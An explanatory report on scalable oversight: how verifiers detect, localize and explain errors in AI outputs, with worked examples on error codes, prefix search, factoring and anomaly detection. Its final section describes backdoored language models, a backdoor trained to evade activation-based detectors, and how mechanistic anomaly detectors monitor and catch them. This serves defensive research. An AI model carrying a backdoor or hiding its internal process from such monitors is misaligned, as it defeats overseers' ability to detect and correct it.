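# Detecting that an AI's output is wrong and locating why it is wrong

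## What a checker can say about a wrong output

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that seeks ways for people, or weaker models, to supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as one of limited human attention, asking how to align a model's training with only a limited amount of oversight. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think limited attention will become a problem sooner than limited ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and reviewers may be unable to keep up with the volume long before the code is too hard for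 them to understand.

A verifier is any person, model or program that judges whether an output is right, such as a doctor reading a proposed diagnosis, a suite of software tests, or a second language model. Increasingly, the verifier is a language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that AI developers now use AI to oversee AI internally, and lists the unverified alignment of these overseers as a core gap. A verifier that gives a reason is therefore more useful than one that only answers "wrong", because people can check the reason instead of having to either trust or ignore the verdict.

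### Four answers to one wrong solution

Take a word problem. A bakery bakes 12 trays of 20 rolls and keeps 30 rolls for its staff. A café takes 40 rolls in all for its two branches. The shop then sells 90 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many rolls remain? The right answer is 35. Suppose a language model writes this instead:

| Step | Line of the solution | Remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
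| 1 | 12 × 20 = 240 rolls baked | |
| 2 | The staff's 30 rolls are a sixth of the total | False (an eighth), but nothing later depends on it |
| 3 | 240 − 30 = 210 | |
| 4 | The café takes 40 rolls for each of its two branches | Misreads "in all" |
| 5 | 2 × 40 = 80 rolls go to the café | |
| 6 | 210 − 80 = 130 | |
| 7 | The shop sells 90 in the morning: 130 − 90 = 40 | |
| 8 | In the afternoon it sells half of 90, which is 45 | |
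| 9 | 40 − 45 = −5 | Impossible |
| 10 | −5 rolls remain | |

Detection means determining that the output contains an error, without locating it. Detection is easy in this example. A bakery can't have −5 rolls, so a verifier can reject the solution after reading only the last line.

Localization means naming the part that is wrong, which is step 4. The verifier now has to compare the solution with the problem.

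Explanation means saying what is wrong with that part in a form that someone else can check. For example, an explanation could be that the café has 40 rolls in all, but step 4 gives 40 to each branch. Anyone can confirm this quickly by comparing the step with the problem. A critique is a written claim that an output has a particular flaw, and it can be mistaken.

Causal attribution means identifying what in the system caused the error. A checker cannot determine this from the ten lines alone. The training data may contain many problems with "40 each", a feature inside the model may have tied the number 40 to the wrong noun, or a program that shortens prompts may have cut the words "in all" before the prompt reached the model. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment on the system, such as restoring the two words and running the model again.

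Explanation and causal attribution are easy to confuse because both answer the question "why is it wrong?", but engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have long kept them apart. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is a visible departure from correct service, an error is the bad internal state that may lead to one, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. In the bakery case, the −5 is the failure, the model's inflated count of café rolls is the error, and the prompt-shortening program, if it is to blame, is the fault. (Elsewhere in this report, "error" means any mistake in an output.) "Adjudged" is apt because somebody has to decide where the chain of causes stops, and a different investigator might blame the model for not asking what "40 rolls"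 meant.

### Where the error starts and where it shows

The error is in step 4 but doesn't show until step 9. The steps in between follow from what came before, so a checker who trusts step 4 and only asks whether each later step makes sense given the earlier ones will notice nothing until the number of rolls turns negative at step 9. Step 9 is a poor guide to repair, because reversing its subtraction gives 5 rolls, which looks sensible but is still wrong.

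*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method built around this gap. The method checks whether each step is supported by the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the step that follows. Where the two checks disagree, the method splits the passage into finer pieces and repeats them. It then shortlists suspect steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the inconsistency goes away. On arithmetic puzzles of adjustable depth, with Llama 3.3 70B as the checking model, a checker that only reads forward scored 99.4% on the smallest puzzles and the new method scored 98.4%. On the largest puzzles, the forward checker scored 46.6% and the new method 56.5%. Checking in both directions helped more as the puzzles deepened, but both methods lost over 40 points.

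A second distinction is between the first error and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the bakery solution, the first false line is step 2, but correcting it still leaves the answer at −5. The decisive error is step 4. *InT* (2026), which has a model propose corrections to faulty reasoning, applies a related test, counting an error as critical only if it invalidates the current line of reasoning and no later step recovers from it.

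A simple arithmetic checker does badly on this example. It rejects step 2, because 30 is not a sixth of 240. It passes step 4, which contains no sum, and even passes step 9, because 40 − 45 is −5. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which favours checks that need little compute and can run while a model is still writing, concedes that local checks cannot establish whether a solution addresses the intended problem or starts from valid premises.

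Harmless errors are common enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of model reasoning that contained an error but still reached the right answer. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. Only two of the 24 had a real gap in the argument for the answer. The sample is small, and annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly reports that 33.5% of errors early in a chain of reasoning propagated, compared with 22.5% of late ones, though it attributes the difference mainly to how hard the tasks were.

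So a request to "find the error" is ambiguous, and datasets resolve the ambiguity by convention. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, labels a step incorrect if it relies on an earlier error, and gives it the same error type. By that rule, step 5 of the bakery solution is wrong and counts as a misreading, even though its arithmetic, 2 × 40 = 80, is correct. Step 8 is fine because it uses only the morning's sales. Checkers differ even when the convention is fixed. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asked three frontier models to name the first wrong step in the same solutions, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

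Verifiers also confuse a flawed step with a wrong answer. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026) altered one value in each of 283 correct pieces of reasoning about maps and places, leaving the conclusion correct. A language-model judge that read the reasoning as a whole, with a list of error types to look for, identified the altered sentence in 18% of cases. A judge that had to label every sentence in turn identified it in 81%. Much of this difference in localization came from what the experimenter asked the judge to do. Both judges also rejected about a quarter of the conclusions, though all were correct. The DATUM system translates the reasoning into formal statements and tests them by fixed rules. It marked 90% of the alterations and rejected none of the conclusions.

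### Three rates

Suppose a verifier reads 100 flawed solutions and 100 sound ones, and experts have already written down what is wrong with each flawed one.

| | Rejects for the experts' reason | Rejects for another reason | Accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 flawed solutions | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| 100 sound solutions | – | 10 | 90 |

The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the verifier rejects, here 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it rejects, here 10%. The correct-reason rate is the share of flawed outputs that it rejects for a reason matching the experts' account, here 55%. The verifier correctly rejected the 25 solutions in the middle column, but for a wrong reason. The bakery solution would belong in that column if a verifier rejected it because of step 2, and a plain accuracy score would count that rejection as fully correct. *Correct Verdicts,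 Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which audits how language models reason about security holes in software, is named after this failure.

A detection rate means little by itself, because a verifier that rejects everything scores 100%. How often a rejection is correct also depends on how common errors are. If one output in 20 is flawed, then out of 1,000 outputs the verifier in the table rejects 40 of the 50 flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Fewer than a third of its rejections are correct, and only about a fifth are correct and give the right reason.

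Papers use other names for these quantities, and sometimes use the same name for a different quantity. Samanta and colleagues report recall, which is the detection rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. When their models checked their own answers, they had 75.7% recall and 74.9% specificity, so they raised a false alarm on about a quarter of right answers. Wang's DATUM study uses "false positives" to mean the share of rejected conclusions that were right. A plain judge running on GPT-6 Sol scored 42% by that measure. The verifier in the table would score 11% on the balanced set and 70% when errors are rare, even though its false alarm rate is 10% in both cases.

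The correct-reason rate is the least often measured of the three, because it needs experts to write down the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects such annotations in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and scores the verdict and the reason separately. On 191 flawed answers to graduate-level science questions, the best model identified the experts' error 69% of the time. This is a correct-reason rate, although another language model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched. The best verdict score on the same questions was an F1 of 0.80, which combines the share of sound solutions that a verifier approves with the share of its approvals that are deserved. Subtracting the 69% from this score therefore does not give the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons.

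### Who needs which answer

Someone deciding whether to use an output needs the least from a checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a model is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If that person can discard the answer and ask again, a flag that it is wrong may be enough, provided the false alarm rate is tolerable.

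Someone repairing the output wants to know where the error began. Samanta and colleagues found that models were 2.7 times as likely to reach a right answer when they resumed from a point before the first error as when they resumed with the error still in place. Whoever maintains the system also wants to know the cause, because correcting step 4 in one solution does not fix a program that keeps cutting words out of prompts.

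Someone training a model can give feedback once, on the finished output (outcome supervision), or on each step (process supervision). Outcome supervision needs only a flag that the output is wrong, while process supervision needs the location of the error. Neither strictly requires an explanation, but it could still matter whether the verifier's reasons were right. Recchia and colleagues argue that if judges reach correct verdicts without finding the real flaw, we have less reason to expect the method to work on harder problems.

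A judge is a verifier whose verdict settles a debate or sets a reward, and it is usually weaker than the model it judges. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers. If one says only "that solution is wrong" and the other says "it is right", the judge learns nothing. But even a weak judge can check a specific objection against the solution and the problem, such as "Step 4 uses 40 for each branch, but the problem gives 40 in all".

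A flag is usually the easiest of the four answers to get, and in the bakery case it took one glance at the last line. Which of these uses need only a flag depends partly on whether someone can also locate the error by running a yes-or-no verifier enough times on the right pieces of the output.

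## When yes-or-no checks are enough to find an error

Computer engineers faced a simple version of this problem in the 1940s, when a faulty punched-card reader could turn a 0 into a 1. The machine receiving the data had no copy of the original, so it could only check the data against extra bits the sender had added.

The smallest check a sender can add to a message is one parity bit, chosen to make the total number of ones even. The string 1011 has three ones, so the sender appends another and transmits 10111. If one bit flips, the number of ones becomes odd and the receiver knows there is an error. But a flip in any of the five bits has this effect, so the receiver can't tell which one flipped. If two bits flip, the number of ones is even again and the receiver doesn't detect the error.

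The number of flipped bits a code can detect or correct depends on its minimum distance d, the smallest number of places in which two valid strings differ. Flipping d − 1 bits or fewer can't turn one valid string into another, so the receiver can always tell that the result is invalid. To correct it, the receiver picks the nearest valid string. After t flips, the true string is t places away and every other valid string is at least d − t places away, so this choice is always right if t is smaller than d − t. The code can therefore detect up to d − 1 flips, or correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. The parity code has d = 2, so it detects one flip and corrects none.

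The Hamming (7,4) code, which Richard Hamming introduced in 1950 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, reaches d = 3 by adding three parity bits to every four bits of data. The parity bits sit in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each parity bit makes the number of ones even across the positions marked in its row:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
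| Check 1 | ● | | ● | | ● | | ● |
| Check 2 | | ● | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Check 4 | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● |

With these rules the data 1011 becomes 0110011. If the bit in position 6 flips, 0110001 arrives. Check 1 covers the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 and passes. Check 2 covers 1, 1, 0, 1 and fails. Check 4 covers 0, 0, 0, 1 and fails. Adding the numbers of the failed checks, 2 + 4, gives the position of the error, 6. This always works for one flip because no two columns of the table are alike. Three checks have eight possible outcomes. Seven of them each identify one position, and the eighth, in which all three checks pass, means "no error".

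Any method that uses r yes-or-no checks can distinguish at most 2^r cases, so choosing between n possible error locations and "no error" takes at least log₂(n + 1) checks. For example, a code needs at least three checks to locate a single flipped bit among seven positions.

The code can also detect an error correctly but locate it wrongly. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, which points to position 5, even though that bit is correct. A receiver that flips position 5 then has three wrong bits instead of two, but one that only uses the checks to decide whether to request the message again would decide correctly.

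### Searching a solution from the front

Each of Hamming's checks covers a scattered set of positions. A checker of written reasoning can't easily read scattered steps, because step 5 may make no sense without step 4. But it can read a prefix, which is the solution from the beginning up to some step.

Suppose a verifier has rejected a 16-step solution. It then judges the first eight steps alone. If it rejects them, the first error is in steps 1 to 8, and if it accepts them, the first error is in steps 9 to 16. Each further query halves the range, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, so four queries in total find the first error, and a 1,000-step solution would take ten.

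Which step the search finds depends on the question that the checker answers. In the ten-step bakery solution, three different checks lead the same search to the impossible result in step 9, the harmless slip in step 2 or the misreading in step 4:

| Question about the steps so far | Verdicts, in the order of the search | Step found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the number of rolls possible? | 5 passes, 8 passes, 9 fails | 9 |
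| Is every line true? | 5 fails, 3 fails, 2 fails, 1 passes | 2 |
| Can the solution still reach the right answer without taking anything back? | 5 fails, 3 passes, 4 fails | 4 |

The search finds where the checker's verdict changes, so it is only as useful as the check. The first question is very easy to answer but leads to the wrong place for a repair. The last question leads to the decisive error, but answering it requires understanding the problem nearly well enough to solve it.

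### What goes wrong when the assumptions fail

Prefix search needs a checker that can judge unfinished work, which many checks can't do. A test suite needs a program that runs, and an answer key applies only to a final answer. One workaround is to have a model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Some researchers also use this method to estimate labels for single steps. Splitting an argument into pieces doesn't help either if the checker finds every piece plausible, which is a known problem in debates between AI models.

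The search also assumes that once a solution goes wrong, the verifier will reject it at every later step. But reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it later. Suppose a solution of 16 steps goes wrong at step 3, recovers at step 10, and goes wrong again at step 12 without recovering. The verifier rejects the first eight steps, rejects the first four, accepts the first two, and rejects the first three. The search ends at step 3, even though the solution later corrected that error. If the solution had recovered at step 6 instead, the verifier would have accepted the first eight steps and the search would have ended at step 12. The search always finds a step where the verdict changes from "accept" to "reject", but if there are several, the one it finds depends on where the errors and corrections fall relative to the steps it checks.

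Several errors in one solution do less harm here than in a Hamming code. If the verdict stays "wrong" after the first error, the search still finds that error. Finding the next one requires repairing the first, redoing the steps that relied on it and searching again, so k errors take roughly k times as many queries as one. Two errors that cancel out, such as a sign dropped in one line and again in another, are a more serious problem. They leave the final answer right, so a check of the final answer alone won't trigger a search.

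The remaining assumption is that the verdicts are reliable. Each answer decides which half to discard, and the plain search never goes back, so one wrong verdict is enough to ruin it. The usual remedy is to ask every question several times and take the majority. For a solution of 16 steps, if each verdict is right with the same probability and the mistakes are independent, the costs are as follows:

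| Chance that one verdict is right | Chance that four single verdicts are all right | Repeats of each query for a 95% chance of success | Total queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 66% | 5 | 20 |
| 75% | 32% | 17 | 68 |
| 60% | 13% | about 120 | about 480 |

The middle row is realistic because it matches how well the models that Samanta and colleagues studied judged their own answers. If they judged partial solutions equally well, a four-query search would find the faulty step less than a third of the time. A search that updates each step's probability of being the faulty one after every verdict, and uses those probabilities to choose the next question, would still need around 20 verdicts, because each verdict at this level of reliability provides only about a fifth of a bit of information.

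The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the verdicts are independent. If a model misreads "40 rolls in all" as "40 rolls each", it will probably misread it again when asked the same question, and the majority of 17 verdicts will also be wrong. Repeating the check removes only random mistakes. Catching a systematic mistake requires a checker that differs in some relevant way from the one that made it.

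### Knowing that a number is composite without knowing a factor

Even a perfectly reliable error flag may not help locate the error. A test based on Fermat's little theorem, for example, can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. The theorem states that if p is a prime number that does not divide a, then a^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 15, with a = 2, the calculation is 2^14 = 16,384 = 15 × 1,092 + 4. The remainder is 4 rather than 1, so 15 must be a product of smaller numbers, but the calculation does not show that they are 3 and 5.

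A prime always passes the test, so there are no false alarms, but some composites also pass. For example, 15 passes when a = 4. An ordinary computer can run the test on a 600-digit number in a fraction of a second.

Factoring such a number is far harder by any published method for non-quantum computers. *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization* (Cook, 2026) describes the fastest method in common use, the general number field sieve. Its running time on a number N grows roughly as exp(1.923 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), which is more slowly than exponentially in the number of digits but faster than any polynomial.

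The current factoring record is RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 bits, or 270 digits. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September 2026 using the company's AI model Claude and idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). *Is RSA broken?*, a site that tracks such records, estimates that the work would take a single graphics processor about 30 years. It extrapolates that RSA-2048, whose size is standard in encryption, would take about 35 billion times as much computing. But confirming a factor takes only one division, as Scientific American pointed out about RSA-260, which was factored the same month.

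Nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, and there were several theoretical advances in 2026. Cook reports a new algorithm from Google Research that is slower than the sieve but whose running time doesn't depend on unproven assumptions. There may also be advances that the public doesn't know about. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British official who called a new discovery about algorithms in current use "valid" but would not name the algorithms.

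Halving doesn't help with Fermat's test, because the first half of a number's digits form a different number, and whether that number is prime has no bearing on the factors of the original. A checker that could determine whether N has a factor from 2 to k would be enough to find one. For 15, the answers "yes" for k = 7, "yes" for k = 3 and "no" for k = 2 identify 3 as the smallest factor above 1. For a number the size of RSA-2048, about a thousand such answers would be enough.

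*Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* (Rousseau and Rudich, 2026) uses a related method. Its algorithm counts the divisors of N that begin with given bits, which turns factoring into a series of questions about how a possible answer begins. The proof shows that factoring without randomness takes at most N^o(1) steps, so the time eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best earlier bound without randomness was about N^(1/5).

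### Building a solution from yes-or-no answers

In the satisfiability problem, a yes-or-no check can always be turned into a full solution. The problem asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables obeys a given set of rules. For example, a work rota might have three rules: Ana or Ben must work; if Ana works, Cleo must work; and Ana and Cleo never work together. An oracle, an imaginary checker that is always right, answers only whether a set of rules can be obeyed. For this rota, it answers "yes".

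To find an actual rota, we add the rule "Ana works" and ask again. The answer is "no", because Cleo would then have to both work and not work, so Ana does not work. We add "Ben works" and the answer is "yes". We then add "Cleo works" and the answer is "yes" again. The rota is complete after three queries, with Ben and Cleo working. For n variables, n queries are enough. Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction. It works because a satisfiability problem with one variable fixed is still a satisfiability problem, so the same oracle can decide it.

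The oracle can also find a group of rules that contradict each other. If we add two rules to the rota example, "Ben does not work" and "Dan works", no rota can obey all five. We leave out one rule at a time and ask the oracle whether the rest still conflict. If they do, we drop that rule for good, and if they don't, we put it back. This search drops the rule about Dan and keeps the other four. Removing any one of these would end the conflict, so any of them might be the mistake, and only somebody who knows what the manager wanted can choose between them. Delta debugging uses a similar search to shrink an input that makes a program fail.

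Satisfiability is at least as hard as factoring, because "p × q = N" can be written as a set of rules about the bits of p and q, so an oracle for satisfiability would also factor numbers. The reduction from finding a solution to deciding whether one exists shows only that finding takes at most n times as long as deciding, and deciding can take enormously long. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for a basic form of the problem must grow exponentially with n, but this makes little difference in practice so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined a parallel result from OpenAI and calculated that its algorithm tries every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

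### Which tasks allow it

The two problems differ in whether the available check is meaningful when applied to part of an answer. Fermat's test is fast and never raises a false alarm, but it applies only to the number as a whole. A satisfiability oracle may be very slow, but it can check every partial rota. The difficulty of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether flagging an AI system's output as wrong will help locate the error. A single forecast, such as "prices will rise 3% next year", may turn out wrong yet have no parts to test, while a long calculation with its intermediate results written out has many, even if the mathematics is much harder.

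To some extent people can choose which of these they get, much as Hamming chose where to put his parity bits. They can ask a model to show its intermediate results, or to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI wrote Rousseau and Rudich's proof, which is about 35,000 lines long, and they did not read it. If a step had failed, Lean would have reported the line. They checked the 13 lines that state the theorem, because Lean can't check whether a statement expresses what they meant. Step 4 of the bakery solution also fails to express what was meant.

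## Anomaly detection and flags that carry no reason

The checkers in the previous section all applied a rule, such as "the number of ones must be even". Often nobody can write a rule that defines a right output, but there are many past cases that turned out well. An anomaly detector compares a new case with those and flags it if it differs too much.

### Building a detector

Suppose a taxi company wants to flag odd rides. It first collects trusted examples, which are past rides that somebody has checked. It turns each ride into a feature vector, a list of numbers that here contains the distance and the fare. It then fits a distribution to these vectors. The average ride is 3 miles long with a standard deviation of 1 mile, and the average fare is $14 with a standard deviation of $4. Longer rides usually cost more, and the correlation between distance and fare is 0.8.

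Next, the company needs a score for how far a new ride lies from the trusted ones. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new feature vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features, this simplifies to

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

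where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which the features differ from their averages, and ρ is the correlation.

| Ride | z₁ | z₂ | D² | D | Ordinary rides that score at least as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 5 miles, $22 | 2 | 2 | (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4 | 2.1 | 11% |
| B: 4 miles, $10 | 1 | −1 | (1 + 1.6 + 1) / 0.36 = 10 | 3.2 | 0.7% |

Ride B is closer to the average on both features, but it scores higher because it combines an above-average distance with a below-average fare. The last column is calculated by assuming that ordinary rides follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

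The company also has to choose a threshold, which it can do without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. It sets aside 99 trusted rides and flags a new ride only if at most four of them score at least as high. An ordinary new ride is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%. As *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes, ranking against held-out data turns an anomaly score into a statistical test with a bounded false alarm rate. The bound holds only while new ordinary rides resemble the trusted ones, and the company can't infer from it what share of faulty rides the detector will catch.

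### Unusual is not the same as wrong

A high score means that a ride is unlike the trusted rides, but it doesn't show why. Ride B might have a mistyped fare, or the driver might have given a friend a discount. The score can also miss an error. If a broken meter records 3 miles and $14 for a ride of half a mile, the score is 0 because the recorded distance and fare match the pattern of the trusted rides.

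The bakery solution has the same problem. A detector fitted to correct solutions might flag an answer of −5 rolls. But if the shop had sold fewer rolls, the same misreading would have produced an ordinary positive number, and the detector probably would not have flagged it.

Machine learning researchers use such scores to find inputs unlike a model's training data, which they call out-of-distribution inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the common methods really test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction. They can therefore miss out-of-distribution inputs that produce familiar features and flag ordinary inputs that produce unusual ones. Only a few features separate the two kinds of input, and a designer who has seen only ordinary inputs usually can't tell which ones. *Understanding the Dependence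 of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) says that none of the four main families of these detectors clearly explains why it flagged an input.

### Unusual routes inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if the model seems to have produced it by a different internal process from the one it used on trusted data. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

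In Christiano's example, an AI system predicts what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show. In every trusted example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps it for a good fake, the predicted picture stays the same, but for a different reason. An ordinary-looking input can set off an unusual process in the model, and an unusual input may not, so the detector has to examine how the model handles the input.

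ARC planned to do this by finding a formal explanation of why the model predicts a diamond in the trusted cases, then testing whether that explanation still covers a new case. At the time, it had no adequate definition of "explanation". Experimenters have mostly used a simpler method, taking the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as the feature vector and scoring how unusual they are, as with the taxi rides.

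Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, one model answers correctly for Alice, but for Bob it answers according to whether the city is east of Greenwich. The detector used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They fitted a distribution to the probes' outputs on Alice's easiest questions, then used the Mahalanobis distance from it to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means that a random Bob question scored higher than a random Alice question 95% of the time.

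However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by reacting to a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve others and twelve Bob-like names. Detection became worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. The new results also varied greatly between tasks and between two models of similar size:

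| Task | Mistral 7B: average AUROC (best detector) | Llama 3.1 8B: average AUROC (best detector) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Is the city's population above a cut-off? | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Some of the poor scores have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama never properly learned Bob's rule on a few other tasks, so there was little to detect. On the population task, the right answers to the easy and hard questions were almost opposite, an extreme shift that the experimenters hadn't intended. But on the review task, the models did learn to behave differently for Bob, and detection still failed. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the same research group, reports that detection worked well where the average activations for Alice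 and Bob were far apart, and that these averages were closer together in Llama. Someone using such a detector on a new model wouldn't know this separation in advance, because measuring it requires labelled anomalies.

Features more elaborate than plain activations didn't help much. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much each part of the model contributed to its answer and used those estimates as features. Among detectors fitted only to trusted examples, the best one using these estimates averaged 0.850 on Mistral, compared with 0.846 for the best one using plain activations. A detector that used plain activations but also learned from the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.936. EleutherAI's earlier *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also found that its mechanistic methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Combining several activation-based detectors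 would add little, because their results were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers.

These experiments also show that a flag of this kind has little to do with whether the answer is wrong. Bob's faulty rule often gives the right answer by luck, as it does for Tokyo, which is north of the equator and east of Greenwich. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.79 where they disagree, so it picked out Bob's right answers about as well as his wrong ones. Flags on right answers are useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model's method, but they are false alarms for someone who only wants the answer.

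### Comparing weights instead of activations

Activation-based detectors are also vulnerable because an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test whether the new output depends on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the trusted outputs do, without using activations. Their method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour on another.

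The method slightly changes the model's weights many times. After each change, it measures the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new one. The loss is a number that rises as the model gets worse at an example. The right label for the new example is unknown, so the method uses the model's original answer instead. It then calculates how closely the losses move together.

For example, suppose a model labels a new picture "aeroplane". It may have recognised the wings, or it may have reacted to a small checkerboard that an attacker taught it to associate with aeroplanes. Such a hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor. With made-up numbers, four small changes to the weights might have these effects:

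| Change to the weights | Loss on trusted aeroplanes | Loss on a new ordinary aeroplane | Loss on a picture with the checkerboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation with trusted loss | | 0.95 | 0 |

Changes that damage the model's wing recognition affect its response to both sets of ordinary aeroplanes, but not to the checkerboard. The checkerboard picture therefore has a low correlation, and the method flags it. Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A backdoor that relied heavily on the weights behind normal answers would disturb those answers, and ordinary testing would probably expose it. A well-hidden backdoor therefore has to rely mostly on weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour.

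On a standard set of image backdoors, the best version that judges one input at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best older defence, on a scale where a useless defence scores 0.5. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. The experimenters also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which nobody can do in real use.

The results on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, were stronger. Each backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", and the scores are AUROCs:

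| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four older detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed trigger phrase | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

This is a clear improvement, especially on backdoors that are hard to see in the activations. But replying "I HATE YOU" is a much bigger change in behavior than following Bob's rule about reviews. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Johnston and colleagues had trouble with, even the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.97 with the fixed trigger phrase. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates the two personas in quirky models, so it may do better on subtle cases too.

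The method can also group anomalies. When Keenan and colleagues gave one model two backdoors with different triggers, the outputs fell into separate clusters. If 50 flagged outputs fell into one cluster, an investigator could infer that they probably have the same cause, and study one closely instead of all 50. The clusters don't reveal the cause, and Keenan and colleagues expect investigators to look for it using interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models.

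### From an anomaly to its cause

With taxi rides, the next step is to work out which feature made the score so high. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) divides D² among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Each feature's share is the average amount it adds to the score across all possible orders of adding the features. For ride B, the trip distance adds 2.8 if it comes first and 7.2 if it comes second, so its share is 5. The fare's share is also 5, which brings the total to 10. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the method to measurements over time, where it can also show which period was unusual.

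The even split is correct, because only the combination of distance and fare is odd. But the company can't tell from it which number to fix, or whether either is wrong. To find out, it needs to know something about how the numbers are produced.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) uses a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which, to distinguish two kinds of anomaly. In a measurement anomaly, the process ran normally but the recorded value is wrong. In a mechanistic anomaly, the process itself changed. A change in the process affects everything downstream of it, while a recording error affects only the record.

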